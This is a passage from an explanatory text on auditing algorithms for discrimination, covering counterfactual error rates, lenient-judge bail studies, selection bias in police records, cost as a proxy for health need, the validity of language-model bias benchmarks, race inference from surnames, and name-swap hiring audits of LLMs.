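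Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail an exam without help, and a model flags exactly those 80 students. Twenty of the flagged boys then get a tutor and pass, but none of the flagged girls do. An auditor who compares the predictions with the exam results finds that the model flagged 20 of the 80 boys who passed, a false positive rate of 25%. The rate for girls is zero. The model looks biased against boys, although it made no mistakes about who needed a tutor.

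Coston and colleagues therefore define error rates using Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without the intervention. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, develop a method for satisfying the resulting criterion, counterfactual equalized odds:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y⁰=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y⁰=y), for y=0 and for y=1

Here Ŷ=1 means that the model flags someone as high risk, and Y⁰=1 means that they would have the bad outcome without help. Despite the similar name, this differs from counterfactual fairness because it concerns a different decision about a person, not a different race or sex, so Holland's objection does not apply. Coston and colleagues also consider it more suitable for allocating help. If a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy, a model that treats her as if she had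 always been male might deny her a tutor.

Nobody observes Y⁰ for students who had a tutor. Mishler and colleagues identify the error rates with three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded result of a student without a tutor is that student's Y⁰, and tutoring one student does not affect another's result.
- **Positivity:** at every combination of group, recorded characteristics and prediction, some students have no tutor.
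- **Ignorability:** among students who match on all of these, having a tutor is unrelated to Y⁰.

The auditor can then use the failure rate among untutored students as the risk for every similar student. Suppose a group has 50 students with low grades and 50 with high grades, and the model flags every student with low grades and no one else. Among those without tutors, 70% of the low-grade students and 10% of the high-grade students fail. Without any tutoring, we would expect 15 low-grade and 45 high-grade students to pass. The model flags 15 of these 60 students, so the counterfactual false positive rate is 15/60 = 25%. The auditor would repeat the calculation for the other group and compare the two rates.

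Ignorability is again the hardest assumption to defend, since a teacher may notice that a student is struggling before the records show it. Mishler and colleagues argue that the assumption is more plausible if decision-makers mostly followed the model's prediction, because the auditor has that prediction.

They also simulate the harm that the ordinary criterion could do. Without a tutor, 40% of the minority group and 20% of the majority would fail. The school already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. A new model satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80% of students who fail and 10% of students who pass. If tutoring always works, these settings imply that the model flags only 38% of minority students who need a tutor, compared with 52% of majority students who do. The model does worse for the minority because a larger share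 of the minority students who needed tutors had them, and the data record those students as passing. If the school gave tutors to exactly the students the model flags, the share of minority students in need who have a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

Coston and colleagues found a similar problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They compared a model trained on all recorded outcomes with one that predicts the risk of another call within six months if nobody investigates. The second model seemed to treat racial groups unequally when evaluated against recorded outcomes, because screeners were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families and investigation reduced the risk of another call. After the researchers adjusted for investigations, the second model was well calibrated for both Black and white cases, while the first underestimated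 risk for both.

The adjustment assumes that the records include everything that affected both the screener's decision and the risk. As a partial check, Coston and colleagues looked at children whom the authorities later removed from their homes. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, the first would miss nearly half of these cases and the second would miss 27%.

### Learning from lenient judges

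Ignorability is especially doubtful for bail decisions, because a judge may react to something in the hearing that isn't recorded. But many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Data from the most lenient judges therefore include outcomes for some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

The same idea would help the lender. Suppose it assigns applications to loan officers by lottery, and one officer approves 95% of applicants, of whom 15% default. The default rate among all of this officer's applicants must be between 14.25% and 19.25%, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Since the lottery gives every officer a similar pool, the same range applies to all the lender's applicants, apart from sampling error. If an officer approved everyone, the range would narrow to a single rate.

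In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) apply this approach to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. They define misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. They measure disparate impact as the difference between the release rates of white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This is a weighted average of the two comparisons in equalized odds, where the weights are the shares of all defendants who would and would not commit misconduct if released.

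We can approximate their calculation from citywide averages. The third row of the table is an estimate, and the last two rows follow from the first three.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
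| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

For example, 56.3% of white defendants were released and then committed no misconduct (76.7% − 20.4%). An estimated 65.4% would have committed none if released, so judges released about 86% of that group (56.3/65.4). The weighted average of the two racial gaps is about 4.7 points, compared with a raw gap of 7.2 points. After adjusting for differences between courtrooms and shifts, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of the remaining 6.8 points to disparate impact and the rest to differences in misconduct risk. They estimate that 87% of judges release white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

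Controlling for criminal history and type of charge reduces the 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a judge's reliance on such characteristics may itself cause disparate impact.

### What must be extrapolated

No judge in New York releases everyone, so the third row of the table requires extrapolation. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plot every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. They then fit a curve and extend it to a release rate of 100%, so the result depends on which curve they choose.

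| Curve | Misconduct risk, white | Misconduct risk, Black | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear (fits nearby judges most closely) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The worst-case bounds are much wider. Citywide release and misconduct rates alone place the risk between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants, which does not rule out zero disparate impact. But if the white risk is 34.6%, the Black risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to disappear, a gap of 17 points compared with the estimated 9. Information from more lenient judges narrows the range considerably. Misconduct rates at a release rate of 80% put the disparate impact between 2 and 9 points, and those at 90% put it between 4 and 7. The conclusion that there is some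 disparate impact therefore does not depend on extending the curve to a release rate of 100%.

Arnold and colleagues also tested the extrapolation on predicted misconduct rates, which they could calculate for everyone from recorded characteristics. The extrapolated averages were close to the true ones. This supports the method but cannot show that it works equally well for risks that only the judge could see.

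The design also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the release decision, and that adjusting for courtroom and shift makes their caseloads comparable. Defendants' recorded characteristics were only weakly related to their judge's leniency, as we would expect if defendants are assigned to judges nearly at random.

An auditor could apply the same method to a risk score by extrapolating separately for defendants the score flags and those it doesn't. This would give the misconduct risk in each category, and therefore the score's error rates in each racial group.

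### Who gets into the records

So far, the file has included everyone subject to a decision. Police records usually omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. Suppose police encounter 1,000 people from each group, and 100 encounters in each group are serious.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in serious cases | 20 | 30 |
| Trivial cases stopped | 0 | 100 |
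| Uses of force in trivial cases | 0 | 10 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 20% |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 4% |

Officers use force in 30% of serious cases involving group 1 and 20% of those involving group 0. The trivial stops lower group 1's average, so the stop records show equal rates of force for the two groups. An analyst with only those records may wrongly conclude that police treat the groups alike.

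*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that many studies of police force make this mistake. Controlling for the seriousness of each case would help, but police records rarely include an officer's suspicion or sense of threat. Even perfect controls would miss part of the effect. Police would not have stopped the 100 people in trivial cases if they had belonged to group 0, so the 10 uses of force against them would not have happened. Together with the 10 extra uses in serious cases, this means that group membership caused 20 of the 40 uses of force against group 1.

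Knox and colleagues derive a correction for the average effect on stopped members of group 1:

effect = (difference in force per stop) + ρ × (force per stop in group 0)

Here ρ is the share of group 1's stops that police would not have made if the person had belonged to group 0. In the example, the effect is 0 + 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points, or 20 uses of force in 200 stops.

The correction assumes that officers report all uses of force and never stop someone from group 0 whom they would have ignored as a member of group 1. It also assumes that the two groups' encounters are comparable, given the recorded circumstances. For some results, Knox and colleagues also assume that police are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops. They acknowledge that comparability is a strong assumption and that nobody can test it without data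 on people police did not stop.

The stop records provide almost no information about ρ, so the analyst has to estimate it from other evidence. Using an estimate from earlier research, Knox and colleagues reanalyzed about five million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. The usual method gives an estimate of 10,000 Black and Hispanic people handcuffed because of racial bias, while the corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

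Better data would remove the need to guess ρ. An analyst who knew that police encountered 1,000 people from each group could calculate that group membership raises the rate of force from 2% to 4% of encounters. Traffic or body cameras could supply these counts. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* suggests estimating the ratio of the two risks instead, which requires weaker assumptions. In the example, the ratio is 2 and would still be 2 if each group had 10,000 encounters, so the analyst needs to know only the relative number of encounters in the two groups.

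### When arrest records are enough

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that records covering only some people can be enough to study discrimination in a later decision if someone else makes that decision. For example, a police officer decides whom to arrest, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whom to charge. The arrest comes before the prosecutor perceives the person's race, so restricting the data to arrested people does not cause post-treatment bias.

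They estimate the average change in charging decisions if prosecutors perceived the same arrested people as Black instead of white. Besides positivity, they assume subset ignorability, meaning that among arrested people with the same recorded details, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. This assumption can hold even if the arrests were discriminatory, if the analyst has everything in the prosecutor's file.

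In simulations with biased arrests, the estimates of discrimination were accurate when the analysis included the officer's report and the person's criminal history and race. About 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. Without the report, the estimates were too low, and at most 30% of the intervals contained the true effect.

Their real data are the charging decisions that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss. Across 25,918 cases, the estimated charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for similar white arrestees, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +0.2. This estimate concerns only the prosecutors' decisions. If officers arrested Black people on weaker grounds or wrote harsher reports about them, the analysis would take those arrests and reports as given.

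In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) dispute an early version of this argument, which concluded that concerns about selection "may be misplaced". But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose the records in the example with stops did include seriousness. Gaebler and colleagues would find 10 extra uses of force in serious cases, and would exclude trivial cases because group 0 has none to compare them with. Knox and colleagues would count all 20 extra uses, because they include force that followed from discriminatory stops.

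Gaebler and colleagues also concede that their approach is difficult to apply when one officer makes both decisions, as in police use of force. The officer usually perceives race before the stop, so it is hard to imagine changing that perception afterwards. An analysis of charging decisions depends in practice on whether the analyst has the same information as the prosecutor. Stop records alone are much weaker evidence about police use of force.

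### Outcome tests and marginal cases

An outcome test checks for bias by comparing how often decisions about each group turn out to be justified. If police find contraband on 50% of the group 0 drivers they search but only 32% of the group 1 drivers, they may be searching group 1 on weaker evidence. The test needs outcomes only for the people police searched, so it seems to avoid the selective labels problem.

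The test compares averages, but bias concerns marginal cases, the people police almost didn't search. Suppose officers search 100 drivers from each group, and we know each driver's chance of carrying contraband.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, same standard | Group 1, lower standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least suspicious drivers searched | 50, with a 20% chance | 80, with a 20% chance | 20, with a 10% chance |
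| Other drivers searched | 50, with an 80% chance | 20, with an 80% chance | 80, with a 60% chance |
| Searches that find contraband | 50% | 32% | 50% |

In the second column, officers apply the same standard to both groups, but the test suggests bias because more group 1 drivers are borderline cases. In the third column, officers search group 1 on weaker evidence, but the averages match and the test detects no bias.

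Near-random assignment of defendants to judges can help here too. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 20 commit misconduct, and a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 25 do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 10 additional releases account for 5 additional cases of misconduct. The risk among these marginal defendants is 50%, compared with 31% among all the defendants the lenient judge releases. If the same comparison gave a marginal risk of 30% for another group, judges would be detaining members of that group at a lower risk.

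Arnold and colleagues point out that even a test of marginal cases can reveal hostility or inaccurate stereotypes but not accurate statistical discrimination, in which judges use race because it helps predict misconduct. Such judges might apply the same risk threshold to everyone and still detain more Black than white defendants among those who would commit no misconduct. Arnold and colleagues find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination in New York, so an outcome test alone would have missed part of the disparate impact.

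Knox and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, an outcome test gives a minimum for the share of stops that are discriminatory. For searches, the argument is that if police would find contraband on 50% of the people they would search regardless of group, discriminatory searches must be lowering group 1's rate to 32%. Even if those searches never found anything, they would have to make up at least 36% of group 1's searches (1 − 32/50). But in the second column of the table, none of the searches are discriminatory. The minimum is wrong there because it assumes that drivers whom police would search regardless of group are equally likely to carry contraband in both groups, which can't be checked from the search records.

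## What if the outcome or the group is measured badly?

Even if a dataset records an outcome for every person, it can mislead an auditor if the recorded outcome isn't what its label suggests. For example, a column labeled "job performance" may contain supervisors' ratings, and one labeled "reoffending" may contain arrests. Data on group membership can also be wrong, and many organizations have none.

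### Constructs and indicators

Social scientists use the term construct for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as job performance or health need. They study it through an indicator, an observable variable they assume is related to it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms attributed to algorithms result from a mismatch between a construct and its indicator. They want developers to state the assumed link, which they call a measurement model, and test it before using the numbers.

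In the simplest measurement model, a recorded value equals the true value plus an error. Random errors centered on zero cancel out when we average many measurements, but errors that depend on group do not. For example, Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. These profiles would exaggerate the average difference in height between men and women, however many we collected.

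We could check the heights in the profiles with a ruler, but we can't measure socioeconomic status directly. A researcher who uses income as its indicator will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income, and can discover this only by comparing income with other imperfect indicators, such as wealth and education.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and one way to test this is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. They also describe the UK's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income over a one-month period starting when they submitted their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn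 £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The developers could have found the problem by checking whether the starting date changed the calculated income.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures the intended construct and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
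|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with validated measures of the same construct | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
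| Discriminant | Whether it tracks some other construct too closely | A measure of socioeconomic status that correlates perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts other things related to the construct | Socioeconomic status should help predict what people buy |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports well-established claims about the construct | People with lower socioeconomic status should have worse health on average |
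| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Schools that rely on test-based teacher scores may teach to the test |

No single check is enough to show that a measure is valid. Two tools that both predict arrests would probably agree with each other, which looks like convergent validity, but they would share any bias in the arrest records. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree that requires several kinds of evidence.

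### Fair on the indicator, unfair on the construct

Suppose a health plan wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it. It has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 400 in each group need the care. In group 0, all 400 of those patients see doctors often and have high medical costs. In group 1, 200 of the 400 have trouble getting to a doctor, so only the other 200 have high costs. Nobody else has high costs. The plan uses a model that predicts costs perfectly and selects everyone whose costs will be high.

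| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 400 | 200 |
| Selected, among patients with high costs | 100% | 100% |
| Selected, among patients with low costs | 0% | 0% |
| Selected, among patients who need care | 100% | 50% |
| In need, among patients not selected | 0% | 25% |

The model satisfies both equalized odds and calibration if an auditor uses cost as the true outcome, but it fails both if the auditor uses need. Improving the model's accuracy would not help, because it already predicts costs without error.

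The auditor can't detect the problem from the plan's cost records, because they would be identical if only 200 members of group 1 needed care, in which case the model would be fair on both measures. The auditor needs other evidence about who needs care, such as doctors' examinations of a random sample of the patients the model did not select. The auditor would still have to assume that the doctors recognize need equally well in both groups.

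### Cost as a stand-in for health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The care programs provide dedicated nurses and more appointments, so they are expensive and places are limited.

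The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The health system in the study automatically identifies patients for the program if their predicted cost is above the 97th percentile. It asks primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

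The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They had the commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, access that auditors outside a company rarely have. They also had the patients' electronic health records, with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, so they could compare each patient's score with that patient's later costs and health.

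The algorithm was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, patients' later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was far from calibrated for health. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

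The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, and that distrust or doctors' own biases may also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

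To see how much this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm's predictions covered, which nobody would know in advance.

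In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms to predict different outcomes, in the same way and again without race. They then looked at the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
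| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms found patients with high costs and many conditions, so a developer could have defended any of them as reasonably accurate. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Doctors corrected only a little of the original algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the program had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the ones with the worst predicted health.

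The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also only an indicator of how ill a patient is. A condition enters the records when a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate how ill they are. The true gap would then be larger than the study found. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgment, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

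The program is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems use need as a stand-in for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. But some very sick patients might benefit less from an extra nurse than moderately ill patients would. Testing this would require estimating the program's effect on different patients, which neither cost nor illness records show directly.

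### Benchmarks for language models

Developers often test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is an indicator, and the construct is something like reasoning ability or bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is therefore a measurement problem of the kind that social scientists have studied for decades. They distinguish four levels:

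- the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a term such as "demeaning text"
- the systematized concept, an explicit definition that states what to look for
- the measurement instruments, such as instructions for human raters or software that classifies text
- the measurements themselves

For demeaning text, the second level, the definition, might list patterns to count, such as comparing a social group to animals or a disease. People with disabilities might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". They could make this criticism without knowing about software, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want developers to write the definition down before building the instrument.

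They find that developers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, give only broad definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as one. Two such benchmarks could give conflicting results for a model because they measure different things, even if neither contains a mistake. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, offers a checklist for designing more valid benchmarks.

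In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different concepts should agree less. They excluded four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four with answer-formatting problems, leaving 48.

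Bias benchmarks did poorly on the first test, since correlations between their rankings varied widely and were often near or below zero. A model's rank seemed to depend more on the benchmark's design than on the type of bias. Its rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. An auditor who uses a single benchmark could therefore reach a conclusion that another benchmark would not support.

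The researchers then looked closely at BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short, ambiguous descriptions of people. In one item, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is merely bad at reasoning.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, has an accuracy score and a separate bias score. Developers report accuracy more often, and Desai and colleagues note that it is frequently the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model. But BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model could therefore improve its BBQ accuracy by reasoning better, without becoming less biased in other situations.

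They found a similar problem with DecodingTrust-Fair, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their race, gender, age, education and other attributes, and is scored on demographic parity. Its results were more strongly related to knowledge benchmarks than to bias benchmarks, by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24), and the relationship with knowledge was negative. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may make predictions that differ more between groups, and so score worse.

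These correlations can't determine what a benchmark measures. General ability may affect performance on most benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it. The other bias benchmarks are also a questionable standard of comparison, since they disagree with each other. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because bias may consist of several largely unrelated behaviors. If so, a developer who claims that a model is unbiased would have to say which behaviors they tested.

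### Inferring race from surname and address

So far, the auditor has known each person's group, but in practice this information is often missing. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US lenders may collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally not for credit cards, auto loans or student loans. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, mention an exception that lets lenders ask applicants to volunteer their race, but only to check compliance with the law. Health plans also lack this information for most members.

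Auditors therefore often infer race from other data. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census figures on the racial makeup of surnames and neighborhoods. It assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. With two groups, a and b, this gives

odds(a | surname, neighborhood) = odds(a | surname) × odds(a | neighborhood) / odds(a)

Suppose half of the population belongs to group a, as do 70% of people with a certain surname and 80% of people in a certain neighborhood. The odds that someone with that surname in that neighborhood belongs to group a are (7/3) × (8/2) / 1, or about 9.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%.

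The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in an auto loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. The case was controversial partly because studies of mortgages, where race is known, found that the method tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

Chen and colleagues explain why. Auditors commonly assign a person to a group if the person's probability of belonging to it exceeds a cutoff, and drop anyone who doesn't exceed the cutoff for either group. Suppose an auditor knows only which of two neighborhoods each applicant lives in. The high-income neighborhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the low-income one has 30 from a and 70 from b. With a cutoff of 50%, the auditor assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group. The table shows two lenders from their paper. Each gap is group a's approval rate minus group b's.

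| | Lender that considers only income | Lender that favors group b at each income |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, high-income neighborhood | 100% of each group | 70% of a, 80% of b |
| Approved, low-income neighborhood | 0% of each group | 20% of a, 30% of b |
| True gap | 40 points | 10 points |
| Gap estimated with the cutoff | 100 points | 46 points |
| Gap estimated by weighting | 40 points | 18.4 points |

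The cutoff exaggerates both gaps because its mistakes are related to approval. It counts members of group b in the high-income neighborhood, who are more likely to get loans, as members of group a. It also counts members of group a in the low-income neighborhood as members of group b.

The last row uses an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, in which the auditor counts each person partly in both groups. Everyone in the high-income neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b, and the weights are reversed in the low-income neighborhood. This gives the right answer for the first lender because group and approval are unrelated within each neighborhood. In general, the error depends on how strongly they are related within neighborhoods.

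If a lender favored group a over neighbors from group b, weighting would underestimate the gap. The method therefore works worst for the kind of discrimination that auditors most want to find. Chen and colleagues found that weighting tended to underestimate the gap in a public mortgage dataset when they inferred race from location alone. The cutoff method generally overestimated it, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff.

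### Bounding the gap when group is missing

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on either estimate can calculate the range of gaps that the data allow. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 applicants each. In the first, 80 applicants belong to group a and the lender approves 50 of the 100. In the second, 20 belong to group a and the lender approves 70 of the 100.

In the first neighborhood, at most 20 of the 50 approved applicants can belong to group b, so between 30 and 50 belong to group a. In the second neighborhood, between 0 and 20 of the 70 approved applicants belong to group a. Across both neighborhoods, the lender therefore approves between 30 and 70 of the 100 applicants from group a. It approves 120 people in total, so it approves between 50 and 90 of the 100 applicants from group b.

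| | Lowest rate for group a | Highest rate for group a |
|---|---|---|
| Group a approved | 30% | 70% |
| Group b approved | 90% | 50% |
| Gap (a minus b) | −60 points | +20 points |

The cutoff method would give a gap of −20 points, and weighting would give −12. Both estimates suggest that group a is at a disadvantage, but the same data are compatible with a 20-point advantage.

Kallus and colleagues give the general formula. Among people with the same proxy information z, such as a surname and neighborhood, the share who are both approved and in group a is at least

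max(0, P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z) + P(A=a | Z=z) − 1)

and at most the smaller of P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z) and P(A=a | Z=z). With two groups, combining these limits across all values of z gives the narrowest possible range for the gap without further assumptions. They also prove that the gap is not identified if, for some people with the same proxy information, both group and decision vary.

Better proxies can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the auditor in the example also learns each applicant's surname, and sorts the surnames by whether they are more common in group a or group b.

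| | Applicants | In group a | Approved | Approved and in group a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighborhood, a-type surname | 80 | 76 | 38 | 34 to 38 |
| First neighborhood, b-type surname | 20 | 4 | 12 | 0 to 4 |
| Second neighborhood, a-type surname | 20 | 16 | 14 | 10 to 14 |
| Second neighborhood, b-type surname | 80 | 4 | 56 | 0 to 4 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 120 | 44 to 60 |

Group a's approval rate is now between 44% and 60%, and group b's is between 60% and 76%. Group a's rate minus group b's is therefore between −32 and 0 points, so the auditor can rule out an advantage for group a. The range is narrower because each row contains only four people from its smaller group, which leaves little doubt about how many approvals each group received.

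Kallus and colleagues observed the same pattern in real data. Location and income left large ranges for racial gaps in mortgage lending, while genetic information about race gave small ranges in a study of warfarin doses. Auditors can also narrow the range by adding assumptions. If they assume that group is unrelated to the decision and the true outcome among people with the same proxy information, the range shrinks to a single value, but this rules out any difference in how the lender treats neighbors of different races who share a surname. A milder assumption, that approval patterns change smoothly with income, narrowed the mortgage range only slightly.

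Even the widest range assumes that, among people with a given surname and address, group a's share of the lender's applicants equals its share of residents in the census data. If members of group b apply less often because they expect a refusal, this assumption is false, and the true gap could lie outside the calculated range.

### Collecting group data

The most direct solution is to ask people which group they belong to. Jacobs and Wallach prefer this to inferring race or gender, which they think is likely to cause harm even when researchers do it carefully. But collecting sensitive information to detect discrimination may itself intrude on people's privacy.

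The European Union's AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, addresses this conflict in Article 10(5), which lets developers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, where "strictly necessary for the purpose of ensuring bias detection and correction". Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues ask in *Fair Enough?* (2023, since updated to cover the Act) whether developers should collect every sensitive attribute for this purpose. For example, a firm that screens job applications would normally have no reason to know applicants' religion or political opinions, so it could not check whether its software disadvantages people because of them.

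Even where it is legal to ask people for their group, they may not answer. If applicants who fear discrimination are less likely to state their group, the auditor has group labels only for an unrepresentative sample, a problem similar to selective labels.

Auditors also have to choose categories. Regoli and colleagues point out that comparing everyone under 30 with everyone over 60 might show no gap, even if people aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than people aged 60 to 65. Narrower categories, or combined ones such as Black women and white men, can reveal such differences but leave fewer people in each group.

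## What can be learned by querying a model directly?

Most of the audits so far relied on records of past decisions. An auditor who can run the model can instead change one part of an input and see whether the output changes. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit must have caused any difference, apart from random variation in the model's answers. This test needs no causal graph, and hidden common causes and missing outcomes are not a problem.

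A model is also easier to experiment on than a person. An employer who has read a résumé can't read it afresh under a second name, but an auditor can submit the same résumé to a model under both names. If the model's answers don't vary from run to run, the auditor sees the result under each name for every résumé. If they do vary, the auditor can repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer occurs.

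These tests identify the effect of editing the input. They do not show whether the edit is a good stand-in for the protected attribute, whether the prompts resemble real use, or what people do with the output.

### Swapping names

Most tests of this kind copy résumé experiments on employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A larger study by Kline, Rose and Walters, published in 2022 and based on about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favor of white-sounding names.

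In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design to 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only the names differed. They asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview, using a setting meant to remove random variation.

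GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored white names. Nine of them favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 other models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

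Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. But the audit includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show that older models in general favored white applicants.

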